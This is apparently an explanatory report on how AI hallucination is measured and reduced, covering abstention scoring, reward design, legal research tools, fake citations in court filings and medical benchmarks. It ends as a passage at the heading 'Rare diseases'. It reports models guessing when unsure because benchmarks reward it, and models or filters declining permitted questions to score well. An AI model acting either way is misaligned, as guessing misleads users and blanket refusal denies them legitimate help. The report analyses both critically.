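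The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how its harm compares with the benefit of a right one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the confidence threshold for answering a diagnostic question at 100/101, or about 99%. A drug dose that a nurse will give without further checks arguably needs at least that much confidence. For a court citation, the threshold depends on whether the lawyer checks it. If she looks up every case before using it, a false citation wastes a few minutes and a real one may save an hour, so even a suggestion at 30% confidence is worth having. If the citation goes straight into a filing, a false one may bring sanctions, so the threshold should be close to that for the drug dose.

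A model often can't tell from a question which of these situations it is in, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in test prompts, much as students in some school exams are told that wrong answers lose marks. One model can then, in principle, do best at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, a model that suits cautious users will do badly with others.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement. The researchers argue that developers optimise models for such tests, so the models learn to guess when unsure, as students do in exams. In their view, adding a few hallucination tests would not change this while the main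 benchmarks still reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong marking, guessing undoubtedly has a higher expected score than abstaining, but the explanation also requires that benchmark scores shape how developers train their models, and the size of that influence is harder to establish.

### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues built at the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both factors. The original version has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in six domains: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and tested them on leading models to filter them for difficulty. A sample question in the grading instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in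 *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Models are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

A grading model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. An incorrect answer therefore loses as much as a correct one gains, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being correct is above 50%.

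In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the 61% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (0.61 × 0.81). The table compares GPT-5 with three other models from the same period. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

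| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, so GPT-5's extra errors came from guessing more often. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but also less than half as many wrong ones. The developers all faced the same public benchmarks, so benchmark scoring alone can't explain such large differences. Larger open models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates than smaller ones. The questions are deliberately hard, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

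By early September 2026, the highest index on Jackson and colleagues' benchmark was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the highest accuracy was 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's models had improved through greater knowledge rather than more abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, far above Claude 4.1 Opus's 48%. But Fable 5.1 failed to answer only 33% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, compared with 31% for Opus.

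Fable 5.1 answered 1.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than its predecessor, Fable 5, and about 1.8 points more wrongly. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, so the models' scores were level. Under the penalty of 3 for a 75% threshold, Fable 5.1 would score about −4 and Fable 5 about −1, and a model that never answered would score higher than either. The two Fable models might have declined more questions, however, if the prompt had stated that penalty.

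In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version with 3,000 questions that leaves out those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score, as the index is now called, of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. So even the highest-scoring model gives a wrong answer more than half the time when it doesn't give the right one. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so current models can be far more cautious.

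Scores from different dates are only roughly comparable, even for the same version of a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 40 in June and about 43 in September. Between those dates, it upgraded its grading models, which slightly raised scores on the affected tests.

In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Finance was not a separate domain, and business was the closest to it. The published comparison scales scores within each domain from the worst model to the best, so it can help a law firm choose a model, but it can't show whether models are less reliable on law than on medicine.

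### When the question contains the error

A model may also answer a question it should have challenged. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tests this in specialised fields with 400 false-premise questions, 200 on health and 100 each on finance and law. Each prompt opens with "As we know", followed by a confidently stated falsehood and a question. In one, the falsehood is that cities are immune from all liability for injuries on neglected roads, and the question is when someone can sue a public works department. A response passes if a reader would realise from it that the premise is false. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 90–95% of the cases they checked.

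The researchers tested GPT-5 and five open models. The basic prompts used widely known facts, and the advanced prompts used more specialised ones, which training text is less likely to contain. The table shows the share of responses that passed.

| Field | Six-model average, basic | Six-model average, advanced | GPT-5, basic | GPT-5, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 80% | 65% | 90% | 87% |
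| Finance | 92% | 72% | 96% | 82% |
| Law | 70% | 76% | 94% | 92% |

The results for health and finance are consistent with models finding it harder to spot falsehoods about thinly covered facts, but law shows the opposite pattern. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that popular legal myths may have contaminated the training text, in which case abundant but false text caused the failures in law. For example, five of the six models failed to correct the claim that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason.

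Many failures may not have come from missing knowledge. The prompt about police also asks who authorises a search warrant, and a model that answers this correctly but ignores the opening claim still fails. All six models failed on a prompt stating that glucosamine, a supplement for joints, has no effect on lifespan, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the prompts that caused the most failures involved debatable claims. The test therefore measures whether models correct users, not whether they invent facts. The false premises had little effect on the rest of the answer. Qwen3 30B averaged 7.70 correct facts per answer with a false premise in the prompt and 7.65 without one.

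The ranking of the models also depends on whether empty or garbled responses count as failures, as they do in the table. When the researchers excluded prompts that had produced such responses, Qwen3-Next 80B's average rose from 73% to 95%, overtaking GPT-5 at 91%. Judging by the published percentages, this removed 175 of the 400 prompts and left only 28 advanced questions on law. Some of the unusable responses seemed to come from safety filters, which were often triggered by prompts about police powers or pregnancy.

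### Training models to abstain

Developers can build a penalty for errors into training. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose three of four responses are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". If only correct answers earn a point, all four responses score 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

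*TruthRL* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The four attempts, one abstention and three wrong answers, then average −0.75. The abstention scores 0.75 above that average and each wrong answer 0.25 below it, so training makes the model more likely to abstain. In the paper's experiments, abstention became more common on one group of questions and less common on another, so the model did not just learn to abstain on every question.

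A model that declines questions to avoid errors usually gives fewer correct answers too. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50. If it declines the second 50, it avoids 35 wrong answers and gives up 15 right ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls this trade-off across several models and datasets. *Honesty over Accuracy* adjusts the penalty for errors instead, so that a developer can train a model for clinics to abstain more often than one for homework.

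*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and rewards abstaining as much as answering correctly. Qwen3 8B rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, many of which concern obscure people and things, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Answering never earns more than abstaining, so the reward alone gives the model no reason to answer. The paper explains that the simplest way to earn the reward with little change in behaviour is to keep giving the answers the model is confident about and abstain on the rest.

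If a model abstains in every training attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, and the model stops learning from that question. *KARL* (2026) argues that fixed rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are inadequate, and proposes a reward that depends on the model's knowledge. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a collapse in which the option to abstain removes both the learning signal and the term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and proposes a fix.

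There is little direct evidence on whether training of this kind carries over to law, medicine or finance. Qwen3's results on PopQA and GPQA suggest that a single round of training can change how a model responds to questions on both obscure trivia and specialist science. But a model can abstain selectively in a new field only if it can detect which questions it is unable to answer correctly, and the error detectors that Vaddi and Vaddi tested worked much less well outside the field they were trained in. A hospital or bank would therefore need to test a model on questions from its own work.

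Such a test needs many questions if the threshold is high. A model that is right 97% of the time when it answers has about a one-in-five chance of making at most one error in 100 answers, which would make it appear to meet a 99% standard.

### Scoring well by declining

A penalty for errors can also reward a model for refusing too much. A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would have an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Refusing questions lowers the hallucination rate even more easily. In early September 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It can't have stored many obscure facts, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. That makes it safe but of little use to someone looking up a legal case or a drug dose.

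Jackson and colleagues reply that no model in their study came close to refusing everything. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. They also suggest halving the penalty, which would lower the threshold to one-third. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0. The change would also put GPT-5 (about 14) above Claude 4.5 Haiku (about 5), so the choice of penalty partly determines which model looks more reliable. The objection has weakened as models have improved, because a score of 0 is no longer competitive now that the leading model scores 67.

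Scoring accuracy and caution separately doesn't solve the problem. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15 of the 100 points in the company's general ranking of models, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would earn all 5 points for hallucination rate. GPT-5's results from November 2025 would earn slightly less than 5 points for accuracy and hallucination rate combined.

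Testing at several stated thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues propose, answers the objection better. The table applies this method to the model that is 90% confident on 50 questions and 30% confident on another 50, assuming its confidence is accurate.

| Behaviour | Score at *t* = 0 | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Declines every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
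| Answers only when confidence exceeds *t* | 60 | 40 | 30 |

Only the model that adjusts to the threshold does well in every column. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number. At a threshold of 99%, however, the adjusting model would decline all 100 questions because its confidence never exceeds 90%, so a test at that threshold alone could not distinguish it from a model that refuses everything.

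## What evaluations in law have shown

Law is a hard field for a model that relies on what it stored in training. A rule that binds courts in Ohio may have no authority in Kentucky. An overruled decision stays online unchanged, along with everything earlier writers said in its favour. Lawyers also identify cases by arbitrary volume and page numbers.

American judicial opinions are in the public domain, and models have trained on many of them, so the text of an obscure ruling may well be in the training data. But few other documents discuss such a ruling, and the best commentary may be behind a paywall. Information on whether the ruling is still good law often is too. Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases in the United States, sell access to citators, services that track how later courts have treated each decision. A model may therefore have trained on an opinion but not on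 any record that another court reversed it.

### Closed-book questions about federal cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of how much American case law was stored in language models. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where trials take place. They put 14 kinds of question about these cases to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, in more than 800,000 queries. Developers have since replaced these models, so the error rates are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

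For nine kinds of question, existing records supplied the right answer. For the other five, such as what a case held, the researchers had no answer key. They asked each of these questions twice, with the temperature set so that answers could vary, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but the method misses errors when both answers are wrong and consistent, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

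Dahl and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not match the record. On the questions with an answer key, the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The table shows GPT-4's rates on six kinds of question. The prompts for all but the last kind included three worked examples.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
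|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | Not asked |
| What did it hold? | At least 60% | At least 83% | At least 77% |

Across the first nine kinds of question combined, error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. But on three kinds of question, GPT-4 did slightly worse on appeals courts than on district courts, and its errors on citations fell as the cases became more obscure.

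Abstention may explain the citation results, because the study counted a refusal to answer as a non-hallucination. Dahl and colleagues describe refusals as generally rare, but they must have been common on at least one task. When GPT-4 was asked, without examples, to quote from an opinion, its error rate was 31% for Supreme Court cases and 0.1% for district court cases. It can hardly have memorized thousands of district court opinions, so it presumably declined to answer. The study's overall hallucination rates therefore reflect both what the models had memorized and how readily they guessed.

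The first row exaggerates the gradient for a different reason. The question included the case's citation, and each level of court has its own series of volumes. A citation to the Supreme Court's series leaves one possible answer, while a citation to the appeals courts' series leaves 13 and one to the district courts' series leaves 94. Random guesses among those courts would be wrong 0%, 92% and 99% of the time. GPT-4 did better than that at both lower levels, but its errors rise partly because there are more courts to choose from. Whether a court affirmed or reversed is a fairer comparison because there are always two possible answers. On that question, without worked examples, GPT-4 was wrong 40% of the time for the Supreme Court and 49% for the courts of appeals, where it did little better than guessing.

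### How well thin coverage explains the pattern

Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids most of these problems. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's cases by PageRank, a measure of how central each case is in the network of citations between opinions. Models made fewer errors on more prominent cases, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate dropped sharply above the 90th percentile. That sharp drop fits Smith and colleagues' finding that the quality of scholarly references rose with the logarithm of the number of works on a topic. A few landmark cases attract a huge share of citations, so moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th may multiply a case's mentions many times, while moving from the 50th to the 60th may add only a handful.

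Error rates also varied with the age of the case. They were lowest for Supreme Court decisions from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice, and highest for the oldest and newest ones. A likely reason for the poor results on recent decisions is that later courts and textbook writers had had less time to discuss them. A training cutoff can't be the cause, because the sample of cases ended in 2015, well before the models' training data did.

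Results by region fit the thin-data explanation less well. Among the regional and specialised appeals courts, known as circuits, the models did best on the Ninth, which includes California, and also did well on those covering New York, Pennsylvania and New England. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential. Perhaps its rulings are discussed less in ordinary text than their importance suggests, but the study did not test this. The Ninth Circuit's good result is also hard to interpret. It hears more cases than any other circuit, but that is little indication of how much has been written about any particular case.

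Training-data density therefore explains the effects of prominence and age well, but only partly explains those of court level and circuit. All of the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not search any model's training text.

Some of the wrong answers seem to come from models substituting familiar names. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often. Story wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, so his name probably appears often in legal text. PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, but frequency explains that choice less easily because lawyers remember him more for his dissents.

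The models also accepted false premises. When the researchers asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, GPT-4 accepted the premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. Llama 2 almost never did, but often because it answered that the real case or judge did not exist. When asked whether each of 15,000 real cases existed, Llama 2 wrongly answered no every time after three worked examples. GPT-3.5 was right about nearly all of them, mainly because it tended to answer yes whether a case was real or invented.

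Asking a model the same question repeatedly was only a partly reliable way to detect errors. Dahl and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the share of ten further answers that agreed with its original one. All four models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors of the four, but it repeated its mistakes more consistently than PaLM 2 did.

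### Research tools that search legal databases

By early 2024, legal publishers were selling research tools that retrieve documents before answering, and some of their marketing promised that the tools would avoid hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without document retrieval.

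They compiled 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so that they could not select questions on which the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached somebody's solar panels. The researchers graded every answer by hand. A grader who had not seen the original marks agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48 answers.

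In this study, an answer is a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the claim. This definition is much broader than fabrication. An answer is incomplete if the tool declines to answer or gives no source for its main claims, and accurate if it is correct and properly supported. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
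|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But among direct answers alone, those from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw had more opportunities to make at least one mistake in each answer. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same number of errors per word, about 26% of them would have contained a mistake, instead of 17%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

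Few of the published examples involve an invented case. The Westlaw tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual holding in *Robers v. United States*. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a California precedent as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. When asked about opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided. The clearest fabrication came from the Westlaw tool, which attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules.

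The tools display the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and suggest what had caused the hallucinations. For each tool, the preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) gives the share of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
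| Source did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong jurisdiction or a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These shares are based on only about 34 hallucinated answers for Lexis+ AI and 67 for Westlaw, but they still show that thin training text was not the only problem. In many of Westlaw's errors, the search had found useful documents and the model misread them. In one, the model attributed to the court a promise that the defendant, the company behind *Second Life*, had made to its players.

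Search failures in law often come from relying on similar wording. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A passage can also match the question but come from a court whose decisions don't apply. The Westlaw tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software hid citations to overruled cases after the model had used them, which would remove the source from the claims that most needed checking.

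### The publishers' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main research tool. The researchers said that Thomson Reuters had repeatedly denied them access, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, which searches only a collection of guides and articles by the company's lawyers. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* objects that the company never intended this product for research into cases and statutes, and designed it to decline questions outside its collection. That is a fair explanation for the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but not for the hallucinations in nearly half of the remaining answers.

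LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) complained that the study had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that the claim concerned a Westlaw tool, which the study had not tested. The published version of the study names the product. LexisNexis publicised the results as evidence that its tool outperformed its rival's.

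Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse than Lexis+ AI. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company replied that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90%. Those tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The two results come from different questions and probably different marking standards, so both could be right. A lawyer choosing a product could not have reconciled them without seeing the company's questions and grades.

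Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions may not represent what lawyers usually ask. They chose difficult questions because lawyers need research most for those, and because the publishers had claimed to have solved the problem of hallucination. The rates they found therefore show that hallucinations persisted, but not how often an ordinary query produces one. Only the publishers know what an ordinary mix of queries looks like, and customers struggle to measure reliability themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, mentions that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard metrics, because checking the answers took so much work.

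Mike Dahn, who heads product management for Westlaw, argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that people should say "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because many take "hallucinations" to mean only fabrications. Most of the published examples would not count as hallucinations by that narrow definition. But Magesh and colleagues argue that a real citation attached to a false claim may be more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the source to discover the problem.

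The 17–33% range describes products as they were between March and May 2024. LLRX (2026) notes that the tests predate LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives the range in the present tense, as the rate at which legal research systems hallucinate.

### Legal research agents in 2026

Evaluations have since moved from single answers to agents that do research in many steps, as the survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions about US law. The models came out between February and June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, basing them on new sets of facts so that models could not rely on remembered answers. The agents could search the web and CourtListener,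 a database of court opinions, and had up to three hours for each question.

The benchmark measures whether an answer is complete and correct, not whether it contains a fabrication. Questions have an average of 9.4 criteria that the attorneys considered necessary for a correct answer. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its cited sources are verified. Partial credit is the share of available points an answer earns.

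| Model | Passed, without tools | Passed, with tools | Partial credit, without tools | Partial credit, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.1% | 23.2% | 52.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

The best model passed 42.9% of questions, but an answer can fail without containing false information. Many failures are omissions, such as a missing statute. An answer must meet all of its nine or ten criteria to pass, so a model that satisfied each one 91% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 43% of questions. Some failures are serious. About 41% of failing answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion.

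The benchmark's source check is its closest measure of false citations. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority the model had named. This figure is not a fabrication rate, because it can include mistyped links to real cases and leaves out answers with bad citations that also missed a criterion.

Taking the tools away cut the pass rate by 22.5 percentage points on average and by 34.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the strongest models lead because they are better at finding and reading sources, not because they remember more law. More tool calls did not guarantee better results. Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of 29 per question, while Kimi K2.6 used 112 and had a pass rate of only 15.5%.

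Averaged across models, the pass rate was 44.2% in health law but 14.9% in family law. Much American family law varies from state to state, so the relevant sources may be harder to find, but the study did not test this explanation. The pass rate was 20.4% on questions that required reconciling several authorities, some of them in conflict, compared with 29.9% on the rest. On questions that depended on whether a rule was still in force, it was 28.7%, close to the average. Outdated law, which caused many of the errors in the 2024 tools, was therefore not a particular weakness of these agents.

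GPT-5.4 graded the answers. In a trial on 45 responses, its pass-or-fail grades matched the majority view of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, about as often as the attorneys agreed among themselves. Because the grading was imperfect and each model attempted each question only once, small differences between models mean little.

Three other benchmarks also can't show how much the rate of invented cases has fallen since 2024, because none of them repeats Dahl and colleagues' questions with current models. Drozdov and colleagues describe LegalBench, an older set of tasks, as a test of legal reasoning in single answers. They also describe a 2026 benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, in which agents work on client matters using a fixed set of documents and must meet every criterion. The law questions in AA-Omniscience are closed-book, but the score counts every kind of wrong answer,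 not only invented cases.

### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known legal fabrications came to light in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too, and they contained more false citations. In June 2023, the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

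This account comes from Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on false material generated by AI, usually a citation. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though the database contains some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database is not meant to cover all false citations or all use of AI in court.

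The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a vendor that checked the page two days later. The total grew by about five cases a day, although some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

Each entry separates invented cases from false quotations and misdescribed real cases. The entry for *Mata* records ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misdescribed cases. The only available breakdown of the whole database, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, covers an early version with 342 entries. Of those entries, 91% involved invented cases or citations, and more than half of that group also involved another kind of error.

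In the study by Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, most of the published examples misdescribed real sources. Many people in the database probably used general chatbots that had no legal database to search, which would produce more inventions. Inventions are also easier to detect, because an opponent can quickly look up whether a case exists but must read the opinion closely to see that its holding is misdescribed. The 91% figure therefore describes the errors that courts notice, and misdescribed cases may well be more common in filings than it suggests.

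The database can't yield an error rate for a similar reason. The number of entries depends on several quantities:

listed cases = filings prepared with AI × share containing a false item that nobody removed × share in which a court notices and says so × share that Charlotin finds

Courts have caught 2,184 filings with false items, but the total number of AI-assisted filings is unknown. That would be 1% of 218,400 filings, but only 0.01% of nearly 22 million. AI use does appear to be widespread. In November 2026, Stanford HAI reported research that found signs of it in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed that year in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. The count could rise even as filings became more reliable. It would double if lawyers and litigants used AI four times as often and the share of filings with false items halved. Even if the percentage caught were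 known, it would not measure how often models produce false citations, because lawyers who check their sources remove the errors before a court sees them.

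## What evaluations in medicine have shown

Much of medicine's enormous literature is free to read. Textbooks, examination guides and patient leaflets describe common conditions in many wordings, and PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, adds millions of abstracts. A model's training data should include plenty of text about the symptoms of appendicitis or the usual treatment for high blood pressure.

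Training data are also thin or missing for other medical topics. The review *Decoding Rarity* (2025) reports that data are scarce for research on the more than 7,000 rare diseases. A hospital's own rules on antibiotics usually stay on its internal network, so a model asked about them will probably give a national recommendation instead. The training text contains nothing about how a drug performed after the cutoff date. Patients' records are confidential, so a model normally has a patient's history only if the prompt includes it. According to Kim and colleagues, training data are also limited in parts of women's health, and guidelines there change quickly.

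Rare diseases are also hard to find in hospital databases. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) points out that more than half of the codes in Orphanet, a European catalogue of rare diseases, have no direct equivalent in ICD, the standard classification of diagnoses. Anyone who used hospital codes to estimate how often doctors write about these diseases would miss many of them.

### Examination questions and article numbers

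Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks designed to provoke hallucinations. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models. Telling a model to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86% of the comparisons, and it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians audited the remaining errors and attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from faulty reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge.

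That conclusion depends on what the tasks asked. An earlier version of the paper describes Med-HALT, a benchmark with seven tasks. Three of them use multiple-choice questions, which *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* says come from medical examinations in the United States, Spain, India and Taiwan. In these three tasks, the model has to judge a proposed answer that may be wrong, identify when none of the options is right, or identify nonsensical questions. Examinations test what every doctor should know, so training text probably covers most of this material densely.

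The other four tasks do test thinly covered facts, since the model must match an article's title or abstract with its PubMed number or web address. A PubMed number is as arbitrary as a clinical code, so a model can't work it out from the title, and few pages print the two together. An overall score for all seven tasks combines both kinds of question, so it can't show how many errors came from facts the models never learned.

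Med-HALT also gives models little reason to abstain. It awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts 0.25 for a wrong one, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 20%. Even a blind guess among four options gains about 0.06 points on average.

Model size could explain much of the gap between general and medical models. In the earlier version, the medical models included MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, each with 13 billion parameters, while the general ones included DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Li found a gain of about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 13 billion to 671 billion parameters would add about 27 points, slightly more than the 25-point gap Kim and colleagues report. Li's questions were not medical, so the match may be a coincidence. Further training on one field can also weaken a model's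 other abilities, but the comparison can't separate that from the effects of size and age.

A fairer comparison uses models of the same size. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, asked models to diagnose rare diseases. OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model, named the right ultra-rare disease first in 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers treat as its general counterpart. Medical training therefore made little difference at that size. The 70-billion-parameter version of OpenBioLLM reached 6.7%, nearly twice the rate of the 8B version. This is only one pair of same-size models, but it suggests that the 25-point gap reflects which models Kim and colleagues compared more than the effect of medical training.

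The physicians' audit is limited in a different way, because it mostly detects errors of reading and reasoning. In the earlier version, seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise examined answers about 20 case reports from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis, but the prompt supplied the details of the case, so they had to recall little. The cases date from 2000 to 2018, so training text may also have contained discussions of them. That could have helped o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which hallucinated when suggesting diagnoses.

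The annotators often disagreed about the type of error. GPT-4o's timeline for one patient left out a gastric bypass from six years earlier, an important clue to the diagnosis. One annotator flagged the missing operation, another said the timeline overlooked the timing of two doctor's visits, and a third said it put findings at the wrong points. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement about the type of hallucination averaged 0.27. Kim and colleagues call this moderate, but it is a weak basis for dividing errors precisely between reasoning and knowledge. Their evidence shows that models make reasoning mistakes when they have the facts, but it provides much less information about what happens when the facts are rare.

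### Rare diseases

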